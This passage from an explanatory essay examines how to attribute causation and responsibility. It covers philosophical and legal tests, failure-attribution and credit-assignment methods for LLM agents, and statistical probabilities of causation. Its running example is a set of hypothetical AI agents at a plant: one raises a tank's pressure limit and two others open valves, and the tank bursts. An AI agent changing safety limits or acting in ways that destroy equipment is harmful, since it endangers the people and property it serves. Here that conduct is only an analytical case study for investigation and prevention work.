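An investigator can still change the result by adding variables. Suppose she records whether only B's valve was open, only C's was, or both were. She can then hold fixed that C's valve was never the only one open, which makes B a cause by itself. The same goes for C. Halpern considers this an advantage, since someone who adds these variables presumably cares how the harm came about.

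It is more worrying if the investigator adds only the variable for C's valve being the only one open. B then becomes a cause and C is no longer even part of one, although the two agents did exactly the same thing. Halpern defends this too, arguing that someone who uses such a model is interested only in whether B was responsible. That may be so, but C's operator would have a strong incentive to propose this model. An investigator who adds a variable for one of two duplicates should add the matching variable for the other.

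### When one flow gets there first

Now suppose that the tank bursts at 9:04, one minute before C opens its valve. If B had kept its valve shut, C's flow would have burst the tank a little later. The original equation is still correct about whether the tank bursts, and L, B, C and H have the same values as before. An investigator who uses that equation must therefore conclude again that B and C are each part of a cause, even though C opened its valve after the tank had burst.

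She can fix this by recording which flow reached an intact tank and burst it. Let b be 1 if B's flow did so, and c be 1 if C's did:

b = min(L, B, 1 − H)

c = min(L, C, 1 − H, 1 − b)

burst = max(b, c)

The term 1 − b means that C's flow can burst the tank only if B's flow has not already burst it. In the actual case, b = 1 and c = 0.

To test B, she shuts its valve, so that b = 0. If she leaves c free, it becomes 1 and the tank still bursts. But under AC2 she can hold c at its actual value of 0, and then burst = max(0, 0) = 0, so B is a cause. To test C, she shuts its valve, but b is still 1 whatever she holds fixed, so C is not a cause. C is not part of a cause either, because any set containing C that would have prevented the burst also contains a smaller set, without C, that meets AC2.

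In this version, the timing alone would have ruled out C, since causes do not come after their effects. The extra variables become more useful if C opened its valve at 9:02 and its flow was still in the pipe at 9:04. But they also require more evidence, and if the blast destroyed the flow records, the investigator may have to go back to the original equation and report that she can't separate B from C.

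Holding c at 0 means imagining that C opened its valve but the flow somehow never arrived, which seems odd. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixing variables this way looks somewhat ad hoc at first, but argues that the method is powerful because it lets an investigator follow a cause's influence along one path while blocking the others.

### Dependence and production

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that people use the word "cause" for two relations. An effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, which is what the but-for test checks. A cause produces an effect if it helps bring the effect about through a connected series of events.

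The tank case shows this distinction. The burst depended on A and the supervisor, but neither produced it, since A removed a safeguard and the supervisor did nothing. B and C produced the burst by forcing material into the tank, though it did not depend on either of them alone. If Hall is right, the but-for test is a good test of dependence that people mistake for a test of both dependence and production.

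This may also explain why, according to *Causation in the Law*, courts mostly hold neither person liable when two people's omissions duplicate each other. For example, a mechanic fails to repair a car's brakes, the driver then fails to press them, and the car hits someone. Either failure was enough, as with the two fires. But while both railways in a two-railway version of Kingston would have produced the damage, neither the mechanic nor the driver produced the collision, and it did not depend on either of them alone.

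Suppose the supervisor and an engineer both had to turn a key to halt the plant, and both ignored the alarm. Each omission is a cause under the NESS test and part of a cause under Halpern's definition, but most courts would apparently hold neither person liable, which is unfortunate. Anyone trying to prevent another burst should still count both omissions as causes.

### Sufficiency definitions and their test cases

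Beckers's 2021 paper brings the NESS test and Halpern's definition closer together. It sets out six precise meanings of "sufficient" and two of "necessary", which combine to give twelve definitions of actual causation. One of these is equivalent to Halpern's. Another treats conditions as sufficient whenever they lead to the harm in the ordinary course of events, and it fails to distinguish preempted causes from preempting ones, a problem Fumerton and Kress had identified in the NESS test.

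The definition Beckers prefers requires sufficiency along a chain of events. Roughly, an action is a cause if two things hold:

- Together with some actual facts, it guarantees the harm through a particular chain of events, whatever happens outside the chain.
- Some alternative action, with the same facts, would not have guaranteed the harm through any part of that chain.

In the original tank case, given the raised limit and the running plant, B's open valve guarantees the burst whatever C does, and a shut valve would not. So B is a cause by itself, and so is C. In the version where the tank bursts at 9:04, only B is a cause.

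Halpern's and Beckers's definitions disagree about people who follow orders. Beckers takes an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting someone. They always obey, they all fire at once, and any one shot would have been fatal. Under Halpern's definition, the leader is a cause because nobody would have fired if he had not acted, but his men are not even parts of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour find that result morally intolerable. Under Beckers's definition, every man who fired is a cause.

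The example is a weaker objection to Halpern's definition than it looks, because it uses one variable for both the leader's order and his shot. If each has its own variable, the investigator can hold the order fixed and ask what would have happened if nobody had fired. The leader's shot and his men's shots are then each part of a joint cause. This doesn't work if C's software opens its valve whenever it detects that B's is open, because there is no separate order to hold fixed. Under Halpern's definition, C's action is then not part of the cause, and a plant that relied on this finding would leave in place an agent that copies whatever its neighbour does.

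The NESS test also has trouble with chains of events. Beckers's 2020 paper formalises it as a series of direct links, so if one event leads to a second and the second to a third, the first is a cause of the third. Suppose B wisely keeps its valve shut, so the tank is still intact when C's flow arrives and bursts it. Under this version of the test, B's restraint caused the burst.

Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition fixes this by also requiring that at least one alternative action would not have led to the harm along the same path or part of it. B's only alternative to keeping its valve shut was to open it, which would have burst the tank through b. Since b is also on the path from keeping the valve shut to the burst, keeping it shut no longer counts as a cause. When B opens its valve and the tank bursts at 9:04, B is still a cause, because keeping the valve shut would have led to a burst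 only by a longer path through c.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a reason to consider what would have happened without a backup that was in fact there. He argues that we are rarely certain of a model, which may only be the simplest one that fits the evidence, so we should also consider versions with some of its links removed. If an investigator removes the link from C's flow to the burst, the model no longer determines what would have happened without B's flow. The tank might have survived, so B is a cause. This is a better reason for ignoring backups than the fact that ignoring them gives the expected answers. The answers are almost identical to those of his earlier definition.

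Philosophers also disagree about whether causation is basically a matter of sufficiency or of what would have happened otherwise, but this disagreement may matter less than it seems. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions of causation, which they divide into competing types. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) proves that their latest definition, which starts by leaving open whether the cause and effect occurred, is equivalent both to one of their definitions based on sufficiency and to a definition based on counterfactuals. Definitions of supposedly different types can therefore agree in every case.

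### Small contributions

All these tests have difficulty when one contribution was large enough to cause the harm alone and another was too small. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50 kg, each is part of a cause, like B and C. But if it takes 80 kg, only the larger polluter is a cause. Halpern says the law would typically count the smaller one as well, though according to *Causation in the Law* courts are inconsistent about this. He would assign the smaller company a degree of responsibility or blame.

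Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects more strongly. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. Jane is not a cause under the NESS test or Halpern's definition. But suppose Julie could not have given less than half a dose. Bob would then have survived only if Jane had given nothing and Julie had given the minimum, so Jane becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

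Dyrkolbotn himself thinks anything that contributed should count as a cause unless there is independent evidence that something preempted it. This is convincing for Jane, since her poison was in Bob's body when he died. It also means that someone who added 1% of a dose is a cause of Bob's death, which Dyrkolbotn accepts. That seems tolerable as long as nobody assumes that being a cause settles how much each person owes.

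### What the tests cost to run

The but-for test needs one run of the model for each alternative to an action. Halpern's definition can need many more runs, because the investigator doesn't know in advance which variables to hold fixed. The 9:04 model has five variables besides B's valve and the burst, so there are 2⁵ = 32 sets of variables to try. With 40 other variables, there would be about 1.1 trillion.

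Halpern proves that deciding whether a single action is a cause is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of variables, but no known method always finds a suitable set quickly. Deciding whether a group of actions is a cause belongs to the class Dᵖ and is harder, because the investigator must also show that no smaller group would do. Both problems are harder still under the 2001 and 2005 definitions.

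Urbaniak and colleagues avoid the full search by sampling. They estimate how often holding a randomly chosen set of variables fixed reveals that the harm depended on the action. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting score is positive exactly when the action is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. However, sampling may miss a set that rarely comes up, and in the worst case finding it can take as long as trying every set.

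In the tank example, B's role appears only if the investigator holds c fixed and leaves b free, which is the case for 8 of the 32 sets. If she drew ten sets at random, with every set equally likely each time, she would miss all eight about 6% of the time. In one of their benchmarks, Urbaniak and colleagues could save effort by trying only small sets, because adding variables to a set that worked never stopped it from working. That is not true of the tank, where holding c fixed reveals B's role, but holding b fixed as well hides it again.

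### Choosing a test

The table compares the but-for test, the NESS test as Beckers formalises it, Halpern's 2015 definition and Beckers's preferred 2021 definition (listed as "chain sufficiency"). The preemption cases use models that record which process took effect.

| Action | But-for | NESS | Halpern 2015 | Chain sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or the supervisor, original case | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
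| B or C, original case | No | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| B, when the tank bursts at 9:04 | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| C, when the tank bursts at 9:04 | No | No | No | No |
| Emptying the traveller's canteen | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Poisoning the traveller's canteen | No | No | No | No |
| B keeps its valve shut, and C's flow bursts the tank | No | Cause | No | No |
| C, when its valve opens automatically after B's | No | Cause | No | Cause |
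| Jane's half dose, when Julie could have given none | No | No | No | No |
| Either of two people who both had to act to halt the plant | No | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

It makes sense to begin with the but-for test, because it takes little work and any action that passes it is also a cause under the other three tests. An action that fails may still be a cause unless the investigator has ruled out duplicates and backups, so she can save the more laborious tests for the actions that fail.

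Halpern's definition is the most informative for someone deciding what to forbid or repair, because its groups show which changes would have been enough to prevent the harm. In the original tank case, either A or the supervisor could have prevented it alone by acting differently, or B and C could have done so together. A rule against opening B's valve would not have prevented the harm by itself, but a rule against having any valve open under the raised limit would have.

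Each wrongdoer's own part matters more when deciding compensation, and chain sufficiency is closer to how courts treat duplicated acts. It is also safer when some agents copy or obey others, but nobody should use it to accuse an agent that refrained from acting. The ordinary NESS test gives the same answers in most cases and is easier to explain to a jury.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that no definition of actual causation has won general acceptance, and that some philosophers have stopped looking for a single one. An investigator can still assess an action without an agreed definition. If two tests give different results, she can report both and say what the difference depends on, such as whether C copied B or whether Julie could have given less.

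## Finding the responsible action when the harm comes late

A harm that appears long after an action usually has many causes in sequence, and each of them can pass the but-for test. A's change on day 1 passes it, as do the supervisor's omission on day 29, the developers' decision to let A change limits, and the owner's decision to install A. All four are real causes, so more testing for causation will not shorten the list, and an investigator needs another rule for choosing among them. Courts have several such rules, and engineers who debug AI agents have others. Learning systems also have their own, built into the calculations that assign a later penalty to earlier actions.

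### Foreseeability and the risk standard

Once a court has found that someone's conduct contributed to a harm, it asks whether the conduct was a *proximate cause*, meaning it was connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. *Causation in the Law* illustrates the need for this limit with England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. Henry VIII's obesity and the timber in Scotland were probably both necessary for that defeat, but hardly anyone would call them causes of it.

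Some courts used to apply fixed cut-offs. At common law, a killing counted as homicide only if the victim died within a year and a day. Under the "first house rule", a railway whose sparks burned down a town paid only for the houses the sparks lit directly. The justification for this rule was that full liability might ruin a young industry. Cut-offs like these are easy to apply, and a programmer could write one into a learning system in a single line of code. But a 28-day limit would clear A and a 30-day limit would not, and nothing about the tank justifies choosing either.

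The most common test in American courts is foreseeability, meaning whether the person could have foreseen, when acting, that the act would cause the harm. Its supporters think punishing people for harms they could not foresee is unfair, and also pointless because the threat of punishment cannot prevent such harms. But the court has often already answered this question in deciding that the action was careless. For example, a court that found an action careless because it might burst a tank has already decided that a burst tank was foreseeable.

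The risk standard, or harm-within-the-risk test, avoids the repetition by comparing the harm that happened with the risk that made the action wrongful. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because the can might explode. If it cuts someone's toe instead and he bleeds to death, his death is outside that risk, so the person who dropped the can is not liable. A's change easily meets this standard, because plants set pressure limits to stop tanks from bursting. But if an engineer had slipped on the stairs and broken her leg on her way to check the new setting, her injury would be outside the risk, even though she would not have been on the stairs without the change.

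Neither test matches everything courts do. An attacker whose light blow kills a victim with an unusually thin skull is liable for the death, although few attackers could foresee it. The risk standard also leaves out how the harm came about, which matters a great deal when other people act between the original action and the harm.

### Later acts that break the chain

Suppose a man puts a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger finds the bomb and relights it because he enjoys explosions, and the guard dies. The bomber expected this harm, so he should be liable under the risk standard. But courts would hold that he did not legally cause the death, because the stranger's act broke the causal chain. They would hold the same if lightning had relit the fuse.

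Hart and Honoré tried to explain such verdicts in their 1959 book. They argued that people ordinarily treat only two kinds of event as causes: free, informed and deliberate human acts, and abnormal coincidences. People treat all other necessary conditions as background. If an event of either kind comes between an earlier action and the harm, it starts a new causal chain, and the earlier action becomes background too.

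For courts to find that a later human act broke the chain of causation, the person must usually have intended the harm, or at least been reckless about it, and must not have acted from a motive that the defendant supplied. The chain stays intact if the person was merely negligent, acted under threat or legal duty, or was very young or insane.

In March v Stramare (1991), the High Court of Australia held that a driver's gross carelessness did not break the chain of causation from an earlier act. At about one in the morning, a greengrocer's employee parked a truck along the centre line of a six-lane road in Adelaide to unload it, with its hazard lights on. March, who was speeding and had a blood alcohol level of 0.221%, drove into it. The trial judge assigned 30% of the responsibility to the employee and his company and 70% to March. An appeal court decided that March's drunkenness was the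 only cause, but the High Court unanimously restored the trial judge's division. Leaving a truck in the middle of a road is dangerous largely because some drivers are inattentive or drunk, so it would be odd for a drunk driver's arrival to excuse it.

The supervisor's omission resembles March's driving. Plants have pressure limits partly because people sometimes ignore alarms, so the supervisor's carelessness does not make A's change irrelevant. The valve openings don't make it irrelevant either, if B and C were just doing their usual work. The answer might differ if B had known about the raised limit and opened its valve to destroy the tank. A court would then have to decide whether software can act freely and deliberately in Hart and Honoré's sense, or whether B is more like a piece of equipment.

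Borrowing this doctrine for prevention is risky. If a saboteur exploited the raised limit, A's operator might no longer be liable, but the plant would still need a rule about raising limits.

### Does causation weaken with distance?

Hart and Honoré's account explains why a causal chain might break suddenly, but not why very old causes seem to matter less even when nothing dramatic has intervened. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks this is because causation comes in degrees and weakens along a chain. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a necessary condition of someone's reading an encyclopedia today, but on Moore's view so many other events have contributed since then that Caesar's causal responsibility "petered out" long ago.

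The usual objection is that distance sometimes seems irrelevant. A poisoner who sends sweets across a continent is as much a killer as one who delivers them in person, and a buried bomb still causes an injury if it takes years to explode. Moore's defenders can answer that time and distance are only rough substitutes for the number of events in between. Very few events come between burying the bomb and the injury, and the same is true of A's change, since the new limit stayed in place for 29 days. But the number of events depends on how finely the investigator divides them. If A's operator could add a variable for each day nobody checked the limit, the chain would get longer without any change in what happened.

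Stecher and Baumgärtner (2024), in *Quantifying agents' causal responsibility in dynamical systems*, offer a way to measure whether a cause has faded without counting events. When the dynamics of a system are known and involve no chance, they compare its actual state at time *t*, *xᵃ*, with the state *x* it would have had without the action:

responsibility = |*xᵃ* − *x*| / max(*xᵃ*, *x*)

One of their examples is a fish stock that grows by up to 5% a year towards a maximum of 80. When someone halves the stock from 40 to 20, his responsibility for its state is at first 20/40, or 50%. After 50 years the stock is about 64 instead of 74, so his responsibility is 13%, and after 100 years it is about 1%. But if the stock dies out whenever it falls below 30, it shrinks from 20 towards zero when it would have grown from 40 towards 80, so his responsibility rises towards 100%.

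On this measure, responsibility fades when something in the system undoes the effect of the action, and lasts when the action pushes the system past a threshold. That seems more accurate than a rule based on elapsed time. If A's setting had drifted back towards the old limit each night, its change would have mattered less by day 30, but nothing was reversing it. The calculation requires a good model of the system, and Stecher and Baumgärtner concede that such models often don't exist.

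Others say that the limit has never been about causation. In the 1920s, the American legal scholars Henry Edgerton and Leon Green argued that courts weigh the interests at stake, decide who should be liable, and then call the result "proximate cause". In March v Stramare, Justice McHugh wanted to keep the but-for test as the sole test of causation and treat every further limit openly as policy. In 2010 the American Law Institute renamed proximate cause "scope of liability" because it did not consider the subject a matter of true causation.

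The main reply is that punishment and compensation are just only if they fall on people who really caused the harm, so a label for a balance of interests is no use. This is a fair point about whom to punish, but it does not settle where to stop tracing causes. Even Stecher and Baumgärtner have to treat effects below a minimum level of responsibility as negligible, and they say this level reflects society's preferences. An investigator may as well state openly what she wants the limit to achieve.

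### The earliest decisive error and the point of no return

Engineers debugging AI agents usually want a rule that picks out one step. They start from a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run of a system.

The best-known rule comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. They leave everything before it unchanged and adjust what comes after it "to ensure correctness". If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. When a run contains several decisive errors, they choose the earliest:

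*t*\* = the smallest *t* such that correcting the action at step *t* turns failure into success

Attribution is meant to separate the source of a failure from its symptoms. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the step where a failure becomes visible may only pass on an earlier mistake. An early mistake is not decisive, however, if it is later corrected.

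In the tank case, the earliest decisive error is A's change on day 1. The supervisor's later omission is also decisive. Whether B's action is decisive depends on how the investigator fills in the rest of the run. If she corrects only B and lets C act as before, the tank still bursts. If she also makes every later action correct, as Zhang and colleagues' wording suggests, C keeps its valve shut, the tank survives and B's action is decisive. Liao and colleagues say only that the run should "unfold accordingly", which allows either reading.

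The rule also requires someone to decide what counts as a mistake. If A had permission to raise the limit, doing so might not be a mistake, and the earliest decisive error would then be the supervisor's omission 28 days later.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment when failure became inevitable instead:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* such that every feasible continuation after step *t* ends in failure

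This is the point of no return. In the tank case, it is B's action at 9:00 on day 30, assuming that nobody could halt the plant or relieve the pressure in the remaining hour. Until then, the tank would have survived if both valves had stayed shut. After that, nothing could save it, so C's action at 9:05 made no difference. But correcting B's action alone would not have saved the tank, because C would have burst it. The point of no return is when the last chance to prevent the harm ends, and taking that chance may have required more than one agent to act differently.

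Chen and colleagues add that if a later agent was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and didn't, the missed check is responsible for the failure. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, the verifier's step is to blame. This rule agrees with their formula only if the check was the last chance to recover. The supervisor was presumably supposed to respond to alarms, so the rule gives day 29, but the formula still gives day 30 because B and C could have kept their valves shut.

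The earliest decisive error is the better guide to repair. *DCFA* (2026), another method for diagnosing groups of agents, describes it as the key point for restoring success, and in the tank case it points to how A sets limits. The point of no return is more useful for deciding when to intervene, because any alarm, automatic halt or evacuation has to come before it. If a plant's monitoring system took ten minutes to stop a valve from opening, it would have to detect the danger by 8:50. Neither definition was designed to decide who should pay, and a court that used the point of no return for this might find that A's operator owes nothing.

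### Measuring when a run was lost

The behaviour of AI agents varies from run to run, so failure is rarely inevitable in the strict sense. An agent that has misunderstood a task might still solve it one time in a thousand. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, deal with this by measuring probabilities. They restore a failed run to an intermediate step, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. The probability of success after step *t* is V(*t*), and each step's share of the failure is

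share = (V(*t* − 1) − V(*t*)) / V(0)

In a failed run, V ends at zero, so the shares add up to one. A step that improved the agent's chances has a negative share.

Shen and colleagues applied this to coding agents that fix bugs in real software. For their main agent, they built curves for 47 failed runs, using 15,576 restarts. The step with the largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code, and it was usually a step in which the agent was only reading and adopted a wrong idea. The point of no return came a median of six steps later. They defined it as the first step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success stayed at or below 15%. For example, 24 restarts with no successes would put the upper limit on that chance at about 10%.

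In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The agent's chances fell gradually, so there may be no good answer to which step was responsible. Even with hundreds of restarts, the method found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of simulated repetitions, though the point of no return was more robust.

The largest drop can also differ from both of the earlier definitions. Suppose A raises the limit in 20% of runs and, when the limit is raised and nobody halts the plant, there is a 20% chance that both valves stay shut. The shares then depend on how often the supervisor responds to alarms:

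| Action | Share if the supervisor halts the plant 90% of the time | Share if the supervisor halts the plant 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A raises the limit | 7% | 67% |
| The supervisor ignores the alarm | 73% | 9% |
| B opens its valve | 20% | 23% |
| C opens its valve | 0% | 0% |

If the supervisor is reliable, A's change is fairly safe and ignoring the alarm adds most of the risk, but if the supervisor is careless, the loss of the tank is already likely on day 1. Taking the supervisor's habits into account is reasonable for predicting when a plant is in danger. As a measure of responsibility, though, it lets habitually careless people take less of the blame, much as a filter based on how people usually behave does. C's share is zero only because it acted after B.

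Shen and colleagues' measurements help to decide when to restart a run. Restarting at the best measured point raised the estimated success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, and restarting at the point of no return raised it to 53%. These estimates assume that nobody interrupts a run that was going to succeed. In a direct test with 240 new runs, fresh starts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing.

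### Carrying a penalty back in time

A system that learns from a catastrophe has to do something similar automatically. In machine learning, credit assignment means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward or penalty, and the simplest method is to discount by time. If the discount factor is γ, a penalty that arrives *k* steps after an action counts as γᵏ times its size. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives 1,000 steps later counts as

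1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

so a system that maximises its discounted reward would accept the catastrophe in exchange for an immediate gain of 0.05. In the tank case, with one step per hour, the same penalty counts as 990 at the moment B opens its valve and only about 0.9 when A raises the limit.

Discounting sets how much the future matters and keeps long sums finite. It doesn't estimate causation, although it works like a strict assumption that an action's effects fade over time. Raising γ to 0.9999 makes the distant penalty count as about 905, but it also attributes to each action almost everything else that happened in the following 1,000 steps, which makes learning noisier.

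Eligibility traces are an older technique for spreading new information over past steps. Each time the system visits a state or takes an action, it adds to that item's trace, which then shrinks by a factor γλ at every step, where λ is a second number between 0 and 1. When an outcome is worse than expected, the system lowers its estimate for each item in proportion to the remaining trace. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, only about 0.2% of a trace is left after 100 steps. The method treats recent and frequent actions as the most likely causes. An agent that had only recorded the tank's pressure every minute would therefore have a much larger trace than A when the tank burst. Such errors tend to average out over thousands of runs, but a plant can't let thousands of tanks burst to correct them.

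Return redistribution is designed to remove the delay altogether. In RUDDER, a method published in 2019, a neural network reads a run step by step and predicts its total reward. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as an immediate reward. If the network's predictions matched the table's figures for a reliable supervisor, the predicted chance of a burst would rise from 1.6% to 8% when A raised the limit, so A's step would receive 64 points of a 1,000-point penalty. That share would be the same whether the tank burst after a month or a year.

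But a prediction can change because of new evidence as well as new causes. Suppose the tank had always had a hidden crack, and an inspection on day 20 revealed it. The predicted chance of a burst would jump, so the penalty would fall on the decision to inspect, and the system might learn not to look for cracks. Shen and colleagues' restarts avoid this mistake if they restore the tank with its crack, because the chance of survival was already low before the inspection.

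Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, works backwards from the outcome. It compares how likely an action was, given that the run ended in a certain way, with how likely it was anyway. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use Bayes' rule to rewrite this ratio. For a burst, it is

P(action | state, burst) / P(action | state) = P(burst | state, action) / P(burst | state)

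Suppose A raises the limit in 20% of all runs and in every run that ends in a burst. The ratio is then 1/0.2 = 5, so raising the limit makes a burst five times as likely as it is on average. The ratio does not depend on when the action happens, so a cause on day 1 can score as highly as one on day 30.

The ratio measures causation only if the state records everything that influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose production orders arrive in half of all runs, the tank bursts only in those runs, and a fourth agent switches on a ventilation fan whenever an order arrives. If the state does not record the order, switching on the fan has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, so it appears to double the risk of a burst, and a system that learned from this ratio would stop ventilating the plant.

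Counterfactual credit assignment changes one action and compares the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, proves that such comparisons give an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under certain conditions. Both versions must start from the same restored state, including parts the agent cannot see, and continue under the same rules.

The text of a run is not enough to tell whether an action helps or harms. To adapt Zhang's proof to the tank, suppose an agent opens a relief valve in half of all runs, following a sensor that the log leaves out, and the tank survives every time. Opening the valve may have prevented a burst in each of those runs. Or it may have made no difference in those runs but would have burst the tank in all the others. Opening the valve helps on average in the first case and harms on average in the second, but the logs would be identical,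 so more logs of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

Changing one action at a time shares the weakness of the but-for test. Because the two valves duplicate each other, neither B nor C receives a penalty. A system would have to change both actions together to discover that opening the valves was dangerous.

### Assigning credit to single steps in long runs

Much of the recent work on credit assignment concerns agents built on language models, because their runs have become long. Zhang's survey cites one set of software tasks in which agents took about 64 turns on average. A common training method, GRPO, has an agent attempt the same task several times and scores each run against the group's average. If six of eight runs succeed, every step of a failed run gets a score of about −1.7, so a wrong action at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible actions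 that followed it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, observes that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as runs get longer.

GraphHCA refines these scores by combining runs of the same task into a map of the states they visited. It estimates the chance of success from each state and credits an action with the change in the logarithm of that chance. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, its success rate was up to 24.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's and up to 4.7 points higher than that of the best competing step-scoring method. Most of the improvement therefore comes from scoring individual steps rather than from GraphHCA's particular formula. The derivation assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. These assumptions are more plausible in a simulated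 household than in a chemical plant.

Other methods adjust how far to trust the score of a single step. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a step's score when most of the variation in the outcome comes from later actions and chance. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes whole-run and single-step scores according to the probability the model assigned to its own response. It reports the highest average success rates among the methods it compared on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. GraphHCA also reports the best results on both, but it was compared with different methods, so neither is clearly ahead.

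*Self-Credit* (2026) has the model cite the turns it rates as critical when it summarises its progress, then compares the cited actions across successful and failed runs. The comparison is a useful safeguard because a model's choice of a step is not evidence that the step mattered. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to mark the first mistake in a failed run, at about two-thirds of the marked steps the chance of success did not fall.

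Better success rates on benchmarks do not show that a method finds the right cause of a rare disaster. GraphHCA gives an action a step-level score only if the group contains another action taken from the same state. The path to a catastrophe may consist almost entirely of states that no other run visited, in which case every step receives the same penalty, as under GRPO. Restarting the system partway through a run would give better evidence, but Shen and colleagues could not exactly reproduce about a quarter of their runs, even though these were software tasks in sealed environments. After a tank bursts at a plant, an investigator cannot restart the physical system, so she would have to restart a simulation of it, and the accuracy of her results would depend on the simulation's equations.

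## Attributing harm when the evidence is only statistical

An investigator can restart a simulation only if she knows what state the system was in before the harm. Sometimes she doesn't, because log entries are missing or because the harm is a disease that looks the same whatever caused it. She may have only a record of how often such harms follow such actions. From that she may be able to estimate the probability that a particular action caused this harm, but she can't establish which action did. Courts and legislatures have had to decide how much weight to give such probabilities.

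### The probability of causation

Suppose an investigator collects figures on tanks like the one in the tank case. Of 1,000 tanks that kept their old pressure limit, 10 burst within a year because of hidden cracks and other faults. Of 1,000 whose limit an agent had raised, 18 burst. The relative risk (RR) is the second rate divided by the first, or 1.8.

If the second group had kept their old limits, about 10 of them would have burst anyway, so the raised limits account for 8 of the 18 bursts. If nothing else distinguishes one burst from another, the probability that a raised limit caused any particular one is 8/18, or 44%. In general, if p₁ is the rate of harm with the action and p₀ is the rate without it,

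probability of causation = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁ = (RR − 1)/RR

If 30 of the tanks with raised limits had burst, RR would be 3 and the probability would be 20/30, or 67%.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) calls this quantity the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the action, given that both happened. The formula assumes no confounding, meaning here that the two groups of tanks would have burst at the same rate if nobody had raised any limits. It also assumes no prevention, meaning that raising a limit never saves a tank that would otherwise have burst.

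The probability of causation is a probabilistic version of the but-for test, so it also fails when there are duplicate causes. In the original tank case, it gives B's action a probability of 0. A low probability of causation therefore doesn't show that an action played no part in the harm.

In civil cases, American and English courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The formula gives a probability above 50% whenever RR is above 2, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used RR > 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility. Under this test, none of the 18 owners would recover damages at RR = 1.8, although the raised limits burst about 8 of their tanks. If RR were 3, all 30 owners would recover in full, including the roughly 10 whose tanks would have burst anyway.

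### When the assumptions fail

Raising a limit might save some tanks, perhaps because their relief valves open less often and wear out more slowly. In the extreme case, the raised limits saved all 10 tanks that would have burst and destroyed 18 others. The rates would look exactly the same, but the raised limits would have caused every one of the 18 bursts. If there is no confounding but there may be prevention, Tian and Pearl prove that the rates give only a range:

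max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

At a relative risk (RR) of 1.8, the probability that the action was a cause of the harm is between 44% and 100%. The usual formula, (RR − 1)/RR, therefore gives only the minimum. An RR above 2 shows that the action was more likely than not a cause, but an RR below 2 doesn't rule that out.

Confounding can push the estimate in either direction. If agents mostly raised the limits of old tanks, age might explain some of the extra bursts. Tian and Pearl illustrate how misleading a single study can be with an invented lawsuit over a Mr A, who chose to take a drug for his symptoms and then died:

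| Deaths per 1,000 patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment that assigned patients at random | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The two studies together prove that the drug killed Mr A, although the formula gives a probability of only 12.5% (2/16) from the experiment alone, and the drug looks protective among patients who chose for themselves. According to the experiment, 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. In the other study, the non-users who died already make up 1.4% of the patients (28 out of 2,000). Everyone who would have died without the drug was therefore a non-user, so the two users who died would have lived without it.

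With both kinds of data, the lower bound needs neither assumption. It is the overall death rate among patients who chose for themselves, minus the death rate if nobody took the drug, divided by the share of all patients who took it and died:

(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

One more death in the experiment's control group, 15 instead of 14, would have removed this certainty. The lower bound would have been 0 and the upper bound still 1, so the data would not have narrowed the range of possible probabilities. Dividing by the rate of a rare event, such as a catastrophe, magnifies small errors.

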